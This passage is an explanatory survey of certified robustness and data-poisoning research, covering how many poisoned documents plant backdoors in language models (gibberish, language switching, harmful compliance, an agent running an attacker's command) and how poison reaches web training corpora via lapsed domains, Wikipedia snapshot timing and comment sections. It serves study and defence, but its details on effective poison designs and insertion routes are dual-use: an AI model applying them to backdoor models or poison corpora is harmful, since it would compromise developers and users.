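The proof considers what happens when the attacker shifts the picture. The cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, so some copies may cross into a region that the ordinary classifier labels differently. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, after a shift of size $d$, the original label keeps a probability of at least

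$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a shift of 0.4 leaves the label with at least 68%, so it still has a majority. A shift of 0.64 lowers this minimum to 50%, and the guarantee doesn't cover larger shifts. The proof assumes nothing about the network except $p$, so gradient masking can't affect it.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. If 90,000 copies receive the same label, their method uses a cautious estimate of about 0.897 instead of 0.9, which shrinks the radius to 0.63. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius that is too large. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

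The table shows their results on 500 ImageNet pictures, using the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

Robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered pictures. Even without an attack, these figures therefore put the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy on the test pictures between 49% and 67% at a radius of 0.5, and between 12% and 44% at a radius of 3. A good attack could lower the upper end of each range.

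### Why the bracket can stay wide

Certified accuracy usually underestimates a defence's robustness, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. Most certification methods that work on larger networks are conservative, so they sometimes fail to prove a guarantee that is true. Exact methods do not have this problem, but in 2019 they worked only on networks of moderate size.

Randomised smoothing is conservative because it uses only the probability $p$. Its radius is the largest that $p$ alone can justify, since some classifier with the same $p$ would fail just beyond it. A real network may withstand larger changes than that worst case. Better mathematics can therefore raise certified accuracy without changing the model. Cohen and colleagues' formula certified more pictures than two earlier formulas applied to the same classifier.

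Sampling also limits the certified radius. Suppose a classifier gives every picture the same label, so no attack could ever change its answer. With 100,000 noisy copies of a picture, the certified radius is still only about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ = 0.5. More samples would increase it very slowly.

The upper end may be inaccurate too, because the best attack found may be weak and leave it too high. Researchers can't tell from a bracket of 20% to 70% whether they need a better proof or a better attack. But if the two ends meet, the robust accuracy is known for that model and threat model, apart from sampling error.

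### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the changes it describes. The ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers little of the usual threat model, in which every colour value may change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the certificate covers a change to all of them only if each changes by less than about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale, where the usual limit is 8. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the certified change falls to about 0.4, less than one step on that scale. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to certify regions of other shapes using other kinds of noise. The ℓ2 certificate also gives no protection against an attacker who sticks a large label on a road sign or crops a phishing page.

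Even inside the radius, the guarantee covers only the label. The smoothed classifier declines to answer when the votes are too close, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this to make it decline often. That might be harmless for a spam filter, but a car that has to recognise a road sign needs an answer.

Most defences for language models still lack certificates, which are proofs of robustness. Rando and colleagues explain that the methods for certifying image models do not transfer easily, because a proof needs precise definitions of the permitted inputs and of failure, and research on jailbreaks usually has neither.

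Researchers could try to prove something narrower, for example that a model still refuses a particular request after an attacker replaces up to three tokens in the request. But that threat model would exclude an attacker who rewrites the whole request. If the proof used as many samples as Cohen and colleagues did, certifying a single prompt would also take 100,000 runs of the language model. Certificates against data poisoning are difficult for a related reason, because they have to cover every model that the altered training data could produce.

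## Measuring how much poison a pretraining attack needs

Nobody can prove that a language model would withstand poisoned training data, so researchers estimate the danger by poisoning their own models. Much of this work concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web. The best-known result is that 250 planted documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a simple backdoor. Other attacks and models may need more documents or fewer.

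### How researchers build a poisoning experiment

Researchers first choose the behaviour that the trigger should set off. Answering harmful requests would be an obvious choice, but it is hard to measure during pretraining. A model at that stage continues almost any text, harmful or not, so it has no refusals for a backdoor to switch off. Researchers would have to finish pretraining and then teach the model to refuse before they could measure anything. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, therefore chose behaviours that a clean model almost never shows, such as writing gibberish or switching from English to German in the middle of a text. (Alexandra Souly also led the StrongREJECT study.)

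The researchers then mix poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, since an attacker who plants text on the web can't choose when the model will see it. They train the model, preferably several times with different seeds, and train a control the same way without the poison. Finally, they test both models on the same prompts, with and without the trigger.

Suppose the trigger is a few Latin-sounding words and is meant to make the model switch to German. The table gives invented results for how often each model switches.

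| | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 70% | 2% |
| Clean control | 10% | 1% |

The trigger makes the poisoned model switch 68 percentage points more often. But the trigger's foreign-looking words also make the clean model, used as a control, switch 9 points more often, so the poison accounts for only 59 points.

Souly and colleagues trained no clean models in their main experiment. All 72 models received poison, and the "control" is the output of the same model without the trigger. This comparison can't rule out that the trigger, an odd string of characters, would make even a clean model write gibberish. But that is unlikely to explain their results, because the trigger had no such effect on the 24 models that received only 100 poisoned documents each.

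Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained clean models for comparison. Their backdoor makes an agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger is present. The clean models never produced the command, with or without the trigger. When the trigger was absent, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples.

### Why the result is only an upper bound

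Researchers attacking an image classifier can try thousands of slightly different pictures, because each try takes only one pass through a trained model. But to try a different poison, they have to train a new model. Comparing 1,000 poison designs with three random seeds each would take 3,000 pretraining runs, so researchers test only the one or two designs that seem most promising.

Write $n(d)$ for the number of documents that a poison of design $d$ needs to succeed. An attacker cares about the best design, and

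$$\min_{d}\, n(d) \le n(d_{\text{tested}}).$$

The amount of poison measured in an experiment is an upper bound on the amount an attacker needs, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack succeeds with 250 poisoned documents of one design, a better design might need only 50.

The design of the poison and the type of trigger can both greatly affect how well an attack works. Hu and colleagues compared two designs, each making up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, or 100 million tokens. One consisted of example conversations and the other of ordinary prose that described the link between the trigger and the command. The prose worked substantially better in most of their tests. After post-training (the later stages that turn a model into an assistant or agent), the prose design had a Pass@32 of 92.7% with one type of trigger and 10.5% with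 another in their largest, 4-billion-parameter model. Researchers who had tried only the second trigger would have concluded that 100 million tokens of poison barely work.

The bound also applies only to the training procedure that the researchers used. A model trained with different settings may be easier or harder to poison.

### How standard settings weakened attacks on image classifiers

Researchers who poison image classifiers have found ways to search for good poison without retraining. One attack, feature collision, starts from an ordinary picture $x_b$ and looks for a similar picture $x$ that a finished network represents in nearly the same way as the target picture $x_t$:

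$$\min_{x}\ \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2.$$

Here $f$ is the part of the network that turns a picture into a list of features, and $\beta$ controls how closely the poison must resemble the ordinary picture. The poison keeps the ordinary picture's label. A model trained on the poison may also give that label to the target, because the poison and the target have similar features.

The search takes little compute, but the poison is tailored to the network the attacker used. It may fail if the victim trains a different network or uses a different training procedure. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) showed how much these differences affect attacks. They first recreated the original tests of four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, running 100 trials of each with randomly chosen targets.

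| Attack | Poisoned pictures | Success rate in the original set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 50 | 92% |
| Convex polytope | 5 | 88% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 500 | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 800 | 69% |

They then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Most developers train image classifiers on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each picture, but none of the recreated tests had done so. With these random changes, feature collision's success rate fell to 51% and convex polytope's to 19%. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell to as low as 18% against ResNet-18, a more common type of network than those in most of the original tests. All four attacks became less effective when the poison could change each colour value by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. Convex polytope had originally used a limit of 25.5. Feature collision had no fixed limit, and although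 its inventors described the poison as natural-looking, in one example it made a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

The original tests had made the attacks look more dangerous than they would be to a typical developer. But the lower figures could understate the danger, for the same reason that testing against fixed attacks overstates how well a defence works. These attacks had not been designed to survive flipping and cropping, and an attacker who expects the pictures to be altered this way can search for poison that still works afterwards.

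Schwarzschild and colleagues also objected to measuring an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. The convex polytope test used five poisoned pictures in a set of 500, and the clean-label backdoor test used 500 in a set of 50,000. Both are 1%, but an attacker has to place 100 times as many pictures in the second case. The researchers found that an attack's success can depend strongly on dataset size even when the percentage stays the same, so percentages from different papers are not comparable.

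### 250 documents in models of four sizes

Early research on pretraining had the same problem. Experiments typically assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models usually train on more data, so a fixed share means more poison. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed as they increased the size of the models and their training sets.

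They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size had a training set of about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three seeds for each, for a total of 72 models.

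Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. A successful backdoor makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. To detect this, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of the results. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, the text's perplexity is

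$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\Big).$$

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they judged the text noticeably worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The exact threshold for success therefore hardly matters, since a threshold of 150 would have led to the same conclusion about the models trained on 250 poisoned documents.

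### Does the number of documents matter, or their share?

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the 13-billion-parameter model.

The larger model needed no more than 250 poisoned documents. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, it would have needed 0.0035% of 260 billion tokens, which is 9.1 million tokens or about 5,400 documents. This is strong evidence that, at least for this backdoor, an attacker doesn't have to control a fixed percentage of the data.

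The result is weaker evidence that the number of documents needed is constant. The researchers tested only three document counts, so they would have seen the same successes and failures if the smallest model had needed 110 documents and the largest 240. The requirement could have grown at most 2.5-fold while the data grew about 22-fold. If that growth continued at the same pace, a model trained on 100 times as much data as the largest one would need about 1,000 documents, compared with 25,000 if the requirement were a constant share of the data.

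Results from partway through training suggest that the true growth is slower than this. The poison was spread evenly, so a model halfway through training had seen about half of it. Models of different sizes began to write gibberish after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the ranges of results for different model sizes overlapped throughout training.

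Model size and the amount of data mostly grew together in this experiment, so more clean data could have weakened the poison while larger models may have offset this by learning more from each example. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that model size may have helped the attack. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison, and their attack succeeded more often on larger models. With the stronger trigger and the prose design, Pass@32 after post-training was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share, because both were the same for every model.

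Souly and colleagues trained some models on half or double the usual data, which helps to separate the two effects, but only over a range of 10 to 40 tokens per parameter. If a developer trained a small model on hundreds of tokens per parameter, the extra clean data might weaken the poison without a larger model to make up for it.

### Three substitutes for a frontier training run

No outside researcher can afford to pretrain a copy of a leading commercial model to poison it, so Souly and colleagues supplemented their own pretraining runs with two cheaper kinds of experiment.

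| | Training from scratch | Resuming Pythia | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four sizes up to 13 billion parameters | One model with 6.9 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Behaviour after the trigger | Writes gibberish | Switches from English to German | Complies with harmful requests, or switches to German |
| What the researchers could vary | Model size and amount of data | How densely and how often poison appears | Amount of clean data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples |
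| Main difference from a frontier run | Smaller models and less data | Far more concentrated poison | A later and much shorter stage of training |

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved at many points during training, along with the state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters), so researchers can resume the original training with poison added. Souly and colleagues mostly started from the halfway point and trained for a few hundred more steps. They varied the share of poisoned texts in each poisoned batch (the group of texts the model learns from in one step) and the number of clean batches between poisoned ones. For a given share per batch, the backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned texts, regardless of how much clean data came in between.

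However, the model needed more poisoned texts in total when each poisoned batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that the number of training steps that include poison also matters. In one test with batches made entirely of poison, the backdoor was strong after four batches of 1,024 texts each. That is 4,096 poisoned texts, more than 16 times the 250 documents in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different behaviours and documents, but it shows that the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every attack.

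Testing such details with the Pythia runs takes little compute, but the runs don't reproduce the conditions of a real attack. The lowest poisoning rate the researchers report for them, 0.1%, is about 600 times the rate in the 13-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. The runs also end soon after the last poisoned data. When the researchers trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly weakened, and its decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

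The fine-tuning experiments gave the clearest test of whether clean data dilutes poison, because the model stayed the same while the amount of clean data grew 100-fold. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to succeed more than 80% of the time. A formula the researchers fitted to these results implies that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so 100 times as much data adds only a handful of poisoned examples. They warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well.

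The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of data did. With 1,000 training examples, cutting GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised that number from 20 to 90. When Llama was fine-tuned with a steadily falling learning rate, poisoned examples at the end of training had little effect because the model was hardly learning by then.

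All three kinds of experiment support the same conclusion, so it is less likely to come from a quirk of one of them. But none combines a large model, a realistic poisoning rate and a harmful behaviour. The only runs with realistically rare poison tested for gibberish output, and the harmful behaviour was tested only in fine-tuning, which uses far less data than pretraining.

### Does the backdoor respond only to its trigger?

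An attacker wants a backdoor to stay hidden, so a high attack success rate is not enough. In the Pythia and fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues also report clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of outputs in which the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share when a similar phrase replaces the trigger. High values on both measures are good for the attacker.

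Suppose a poisoned model switches to German whenever it sees any unfamiliar Latin-sounding phrase. Its attack success rate could be 100%, and so could its clean accuracy if the ordinary prompts contain no such phrases. Its near-trigger accuracy would be close to zero, because it reacts to a whole class of phrases. Users are therefore more likely to set off the backdoor by accident than if it responded only to the exact trigger.

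For one Llama model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, the researchers report 96% compliance with harmful requests, 100% clean accuracy and 93% near-trigger accuracy. The backdoor was therefore fairly precise, although a similar phrase still set it off 7% of the time. In the Pythia tests with fully poisoned batches, near-trigger accuracy fell but clean accuracy did not. During further clean training, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, while the attack success rate declined only slowly. An attacker may therefore benefit if the poison appears early in training, because later training can make the backdoor more precise.

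These measures don't replace an unpoisoned control model, because that model might also respond unusually to the exact trigger, and neither clean accuracy nor near-trigger accuracy would detect that.

### What the near-constant number leaves open

Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, announced it under the headline "A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size". But the largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The announcement limits the finding to Anthropic's set-up of simple backdoors and low-stakes behaviours. According to a passage quoted in Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned*, it is unclear how far the trend will hold for larger models, or for more complex behaviours such as writing insecure code.

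Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant. The model has to recognise the trigger and stop producing sensible text, but it doesn't have to choose the right moment or produce anything useful. Souly and colleagues describe it as a collapse of the model's output and leave to future work whether complex behaviours need more poison.

Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that a complex behaviour may not need vastly more poison than gibberish does. Their backdoor requires an agent to produce a particular working command. Most of their experiments used 100 million tokens of poison, about 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment's 250 documents. But the attack still worked some of the time on the 4-billion-parameter model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the gibberish experiment's total. The comparison has limits, because the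 researchers did only one run at each of the lower poisoning rates and measured success by Pass@32. Their largest model was also less than a third of the size of the largest in the gibberish study.

The near-constant number of documents also does not show whether a backdoor survives realistic post-training, or whether an attacker's documents would reach the training data at all. Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because larger training sets give attackers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays about the same. The claim about more places to plant text is an assumption about how developers collect data, and their experiments do not test it.

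### When poison lowers a model's general quality

Poison can also make a model slightly worse at everything, whether or not a trigger is present. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this effect by comparing each poisoned model with a clean control that had the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. They tested both models on clean text and calculated the relative rise in perplexity,

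$$\Delta = \frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean control}} - 1.$$

Perplexity here measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, not how improbable its own output is. If the control's perplexity is 20 and the poisoned model's is 21, then $\Delta$ is 5%.

The models had between 135 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The poison was again gibberish or a switch of language after a trigger, but the researchers used higher poisoning rates than most studies of backdoors, because they wanted to measure overall damage. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law in the poisoning rate $\varepsilon$,

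$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

The exponent $a$ determines how quickly the damage shrinks as poison becomes rarer. Halving the poisoning rate halves the damage if $a$ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter if $a$ is 2. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed during training. Near the end of the planned training, both $a$ and $C$ were higher for larger models.

### Why a smooth model would give an exponent of 2

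This result needs an explanation, because a simple argument predicts an exponent of exactly 2. Take a model with a single parameter $\theta$. Suppose its loss on clean data is $\theta^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and its loss on poison is $(\theta - 1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, training minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\theta^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\frac{(\theta-1)^2}{2}.$$

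The minimum is at $\theta = \varepsilon$, so 1% poison moves the parameter by 0.01. The clean loss there is $\varepsilon^2/2$, or 0.00005. With 2% poison, the parameter moves twice as far and the clean loss rises four times as much.

Halder and colleagues prove the same for models with many parameters, provided the losses are smooth and training on clean data ends at a proper minimum of the clean loss. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so this move has no first-order effect and the damage grows as $\varepsilon^2$. For small changes, $\Delta$ is about equal to the rise in loss. If training stops before the minimum, the clean loss still has a slope, which adds a term proportional to $\varepsilon$. Neither case produces a fractional power law by itself.

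The researchers therefore looked for a part of training that breaks these assumptions. Their proposed explanation is that the loss changes very slowly in many directions of the parameter space. A model learns these flat directions last, so when training ends it has learned some of them only partly. With more training, the remaining error on clean data shrinks in proportion to $T^{-\beta}$, where $T$ is the training time, while the influence of the poison grows in proportion to $T^{\gamma}$. At the point where the two effects balance, the theory gives

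$$a = \frac{2\beta}{\beta+\gamma}.$$

For example, if $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1.33. The exponent approaches 2 as $\beta$ grows, and a large $\beta$ corresponds to a model with few flat directions.

The theorem about smooth models is solid, but the explanation for language models is less certain. The researchers solved a much simpler regression model exactly and confirmed its predictions in simulations. To apply the idea to language models, they had to assume that poison affects the flat directions in a particular way and that training ends near the point of balance. They measured the flat directions directly in one model of about 168 million parameters and found many, which supports one of the assumptions. They say the link to real training has not yet been established.

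### What a drifting exponent means for extrapolation

If damage followed a power law with a fixed exponent, researchers could measure it at high poisoning rates and calculate it for low ones. But small differences in the exponent greatly change the prediction when the two rates are far apart, as when someone uses a 10% rise in perplexity at a poisoning rate of 10% to predict the rise at 0.01%, a rate 1,000 times lower.

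| Exponent | Predicted rise in perplexity at a rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.00001% |

The predictions differ by a factor of 1,000. The exponent changes with model size and training time, so researchers can't safely use a value from a small model, or from earlier in training, for a large one.

If the exponent changes with model size, a larger model can also look more vulnerable than a smaller one at one poisoning rate and less vulnerable at another. Suppose a small model follows $\Delta = \varepsilon$ and a large one follows $\Delta = 2\varepsilon^{1.3}$. At a poisoning rate of 20%, perplexity rises by 20% for the small model and 25% for the large one. At a rate of 1%, it rises by 1% for the small model and only 0.5% for the large one.

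Halder and colleagues caution that the law they observed may also fail at arbitrarily small poisoning rates, and they call for experiments at those rates. They base this on the simplified regression model, in which the exponent depends on how much data there is for each parameter. With one setting for how often extreme values occur, the exponent is 1 if data is plentiful and 0.5 if data is limited and poison is very rare.

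The poisoning rate is a natural measure for effects on general quality, because poisoned and clean text influence the same predictions. A backdoor affects only what the model does after a trigger that clean text almost never contains, so adding clean data does little to weaken it. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors, though neither study tests the explanation directly.

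The two kinds of damage can occur separately. Souly and colleagues' backdoored Pythia model scored within about one percentage point of the clean model on ordinary benchmarks. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on average, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. A developer who checked only general quality would not have detected the poisoning in either case.

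## Estimating whether poison reaches the training corpus

Souly and colleagues put their 250 poisoned documents straight into the training data. An attacker on the open web depends on steps that other people control. A crawler has to download the page and another program has to extract its text. Developers then remove duplicates and pages that look like spam or bad prose, and some have a language model rewrite what remains. Most laboratory studies of poisoning skip these steps. If 99 in 100 poisoned pages were lost in them, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 pages to get 250 into the corpus, and the attack would be much less practical than it looks in the laboratory.

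### Lapsed domains and image datasets

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied whether an attacker could get poison into a real dataset. They examined ten image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions or names, so anyone who buys a listed domain after its registration lapses controls what later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for $60 or less.

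The low price matters only if people still download the datasets, and most users might have downloaded them years earlier. To check, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning only an error message. They counted a download when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those domains, and at least half of its requests to the domains were for those pictures. This rule excluded ordinary crawlers, but it also missed people who downloaded from several addresses. The researchers still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

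The researchers also simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. The attack made the model mislabel the target picture 60% of the time.

They found no sign that anyone had used this method in the two datasets they checked. Six datasets have since added digital fingerprints of their pictures, which let downloaders discard any picture that has changed, so the $60 figure from 2023 may not hold today. The method doesn't work on collections that store the pages themselves, such as Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build many language-model corpora.

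### The 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia

Developers who train on Wikipedia use its regular snapshots instead of the live site. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in any snapshot that copies the article before the revert. Carlini and colleagues estimated how often a well-timed edit would end up in a snapshot.

They used public records to work out when past snapshots had copied each article and how well this predicted the next snapshot. Most predictions were correct to within about half an hour. They took the speed of reversions from 18 months of real edits. An edit fails if it comes after the snapshot has copied the article, or if editors revert it beforehand. For $N$ articles, the estimated share of edits that get in is

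$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[e_i \le \ell_i]\,(1-r_i).$$

Here $e_i$ is the time of the edit, $\ell_i$ is the earliest time at which the snapshot could have copied article $i$, and $r_i$ is the chance that editors revert the edit before the latest time at which the snapshot could have copied the article. Suppose 20 of 100 articles are edited early enough, and each of those 20 edits has a 30% chance of lasting until the snapshot. On average, six edits would enter the snapshot, so the estimate would be 6%.

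The result for English Wikipedia was 6.5%. For 35 other languages it ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

Carlini and colleagues call the 6.5% conservative because they assumed the worse case for the attacker where the timing was uncertain, and allowed only one attempt per article. However, they also favoured the attacker by choosing the timing that gave the best result on the same data they used for the estimate, and by ignoring bans and editing limits, which would probably stop anyone who altered thousands of articles at once. For ethical reasons they made no edits, so nobody knows whether editors would notice poison faster or more slowly than ordinary vandalism. The 6.5% is therefore a reasonable estimate of the average chance that one edit reaches the training corpus, but not of the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison.

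Wikipedia is also a small part of modern corpora. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus of the open model Olmo 3. Even if an attacker altered 6.5% of those articles, they would affect about 0.004% of the corpus's documents.

### From a web comment to the corpus

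Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections, which let outsiders add text to many kinds of website. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random crawled page puts poison in the final corpus:

$$\underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{not filtered}} \approx 0.0013.$$

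The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

The researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of such pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through public tools. The extraction program kept the planted text 71.9% of the time. About 28.8% of the pages passed rules on matters such as length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed an English-language filter, and 47.1% of the pages that remained passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. The language filter would matter less to a developer who wants text in many languages.

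At this rate, getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take about 186,000 pages (250/0.0013445). The table shows where the rest would drop out.

| Stage | Pages left on average | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the crawl | 186,000 | |
| Page has comments | 6,300 | Measured on real pages |
| Planted text is extracted | 4,500 | Simulated on altered copies of real pages |
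| Page passes the filters | 250 | Simulated with Dolma 3's public filters |

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. But to reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to plant text on every page in the crawl that has comments, so the comparison describes the maximum exposure rather than a likely attack.

### What the 0.13% leaves out

Nobody tested whether real websites would have published the comments. To avoid harm, Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites, and the comments they replaced in the stored pages had already got past any moderators and spam filters. If moderation and spam removal caught 90% of planted comments, an attacker would have to post on 1.86 million pages instead of 186,000.

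The 3.4% also includes pages that display comments, whether or not they accept new ones. In a separate, larger sample, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted posts from people without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the inclusion rate to about 0.03% and raise the number of pages to about 820,000. A crawler would also have to visit the page again after the comment appeared, and HALFLIFE has no term for that.

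Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the pages that passed the earlier steps. Graf and colleagues measured the filters on pages with comments in general. Sites that let anyone post may contain more spam, so filters may reject their pages more often.

Failures of planted comments can also be correlated. If each of the 186,000 pages independently had a 0.13% chance of yielding a surviving document, the number of survivors would rarely fall outside 218 to 282. But 85% of the pages with comments in the larger sample use WordPress, so a single spam rule could remove most of the planted comments. An attack could therefore average 250 surviving documents by leaving 500 half the time and none the other half.

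Removing duplicates made no difference in the test because it compared whole pages, and two pages with different articles are not duplicates even if the same comment appears under both. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three stages of duplicate removal for the real Dolma 3 corpus, and any stage that compared passages instead of pages might catch a repeated comment.

Even 250 surviving comments might not be enough. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained 420,000 tokens, whereas 250 of these comments would contain only about 9,400 words. Graf and colleagues separately tested the effect of their own kind of poison by training small models on it.

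### How much the choice of filters matters

Outsiders can't inspect companies' crawlers and filters, so Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl and Dolma 3's public filters as stand-ins. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of stand-in can matter. They collected text and code from Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers material with deliberate errors, and ran it through reproductions of the pipelines behind several public datasets.

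The DCLM-baseline pipeline kept 0.1% of the text, FineWeb's kept 13.0% and C4's kept 50.8%. These rates are for whole documents, so they can't simply replace HALFLIFE's 5.5%. But one public pipeline kept about 500 times as much of the same text as another, so a result from a single pipeline is weak evidence about a company's private one.

The strictest pipeline, DCLM-baseline, was not necessarily better at recognising poison, since it kept only 0.2% of an unfiltered web sample and 1.2% of documents that FineWeb had already accepted. Most of the Poison Fountain text that the pipelines removed had failed a rule requiring most words to contain a letter, and that rule removed genuine technical documentation even more often.

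Poison Fountain's code passed a code-filtering pipeline 93.6% of the time, against 95.0% for ordinary GitHub code, although human reviewers found defects in about two thirds of a sample. The test assumes that the code would first reach a public repository. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tested data from three published poisoning attacks, and the poisoned and clean versions survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of each other. Because filters like these remove poisoned and clean documents at similar rates, they reduce the number of poisoned documents but may hardly change the poisoned share of the corpus.

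### Advertisements and rewriting

An attacker could also use advertising networks to put poison on a huge number of pages, but Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the crawler stores a page before the advertisements load.

They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose contents don't become part of the page's text. Another 5.6% of the slots contained text, but it was either automatic links from Google or stray computer code. The chance that an advertiser's text gets extracted was therefore effectively zero, and so is the whole product, however many pages carry the advertisement. The result does not cover sponsored articles.

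Some developers also have a language model rephrase web text before training on it. To test how this affects poison, Graf and colleagues took documents that had passed all the filters and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia.

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | The trigger and the characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of an instruction after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
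| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Claim that one company or product is better than a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

The content of the harmful answers survived 70.0% of the time, but a backdoor works only if its trigger survives too. A judge model classified whether the claims and the harmful content had survived, so those rates may contain classification errors.

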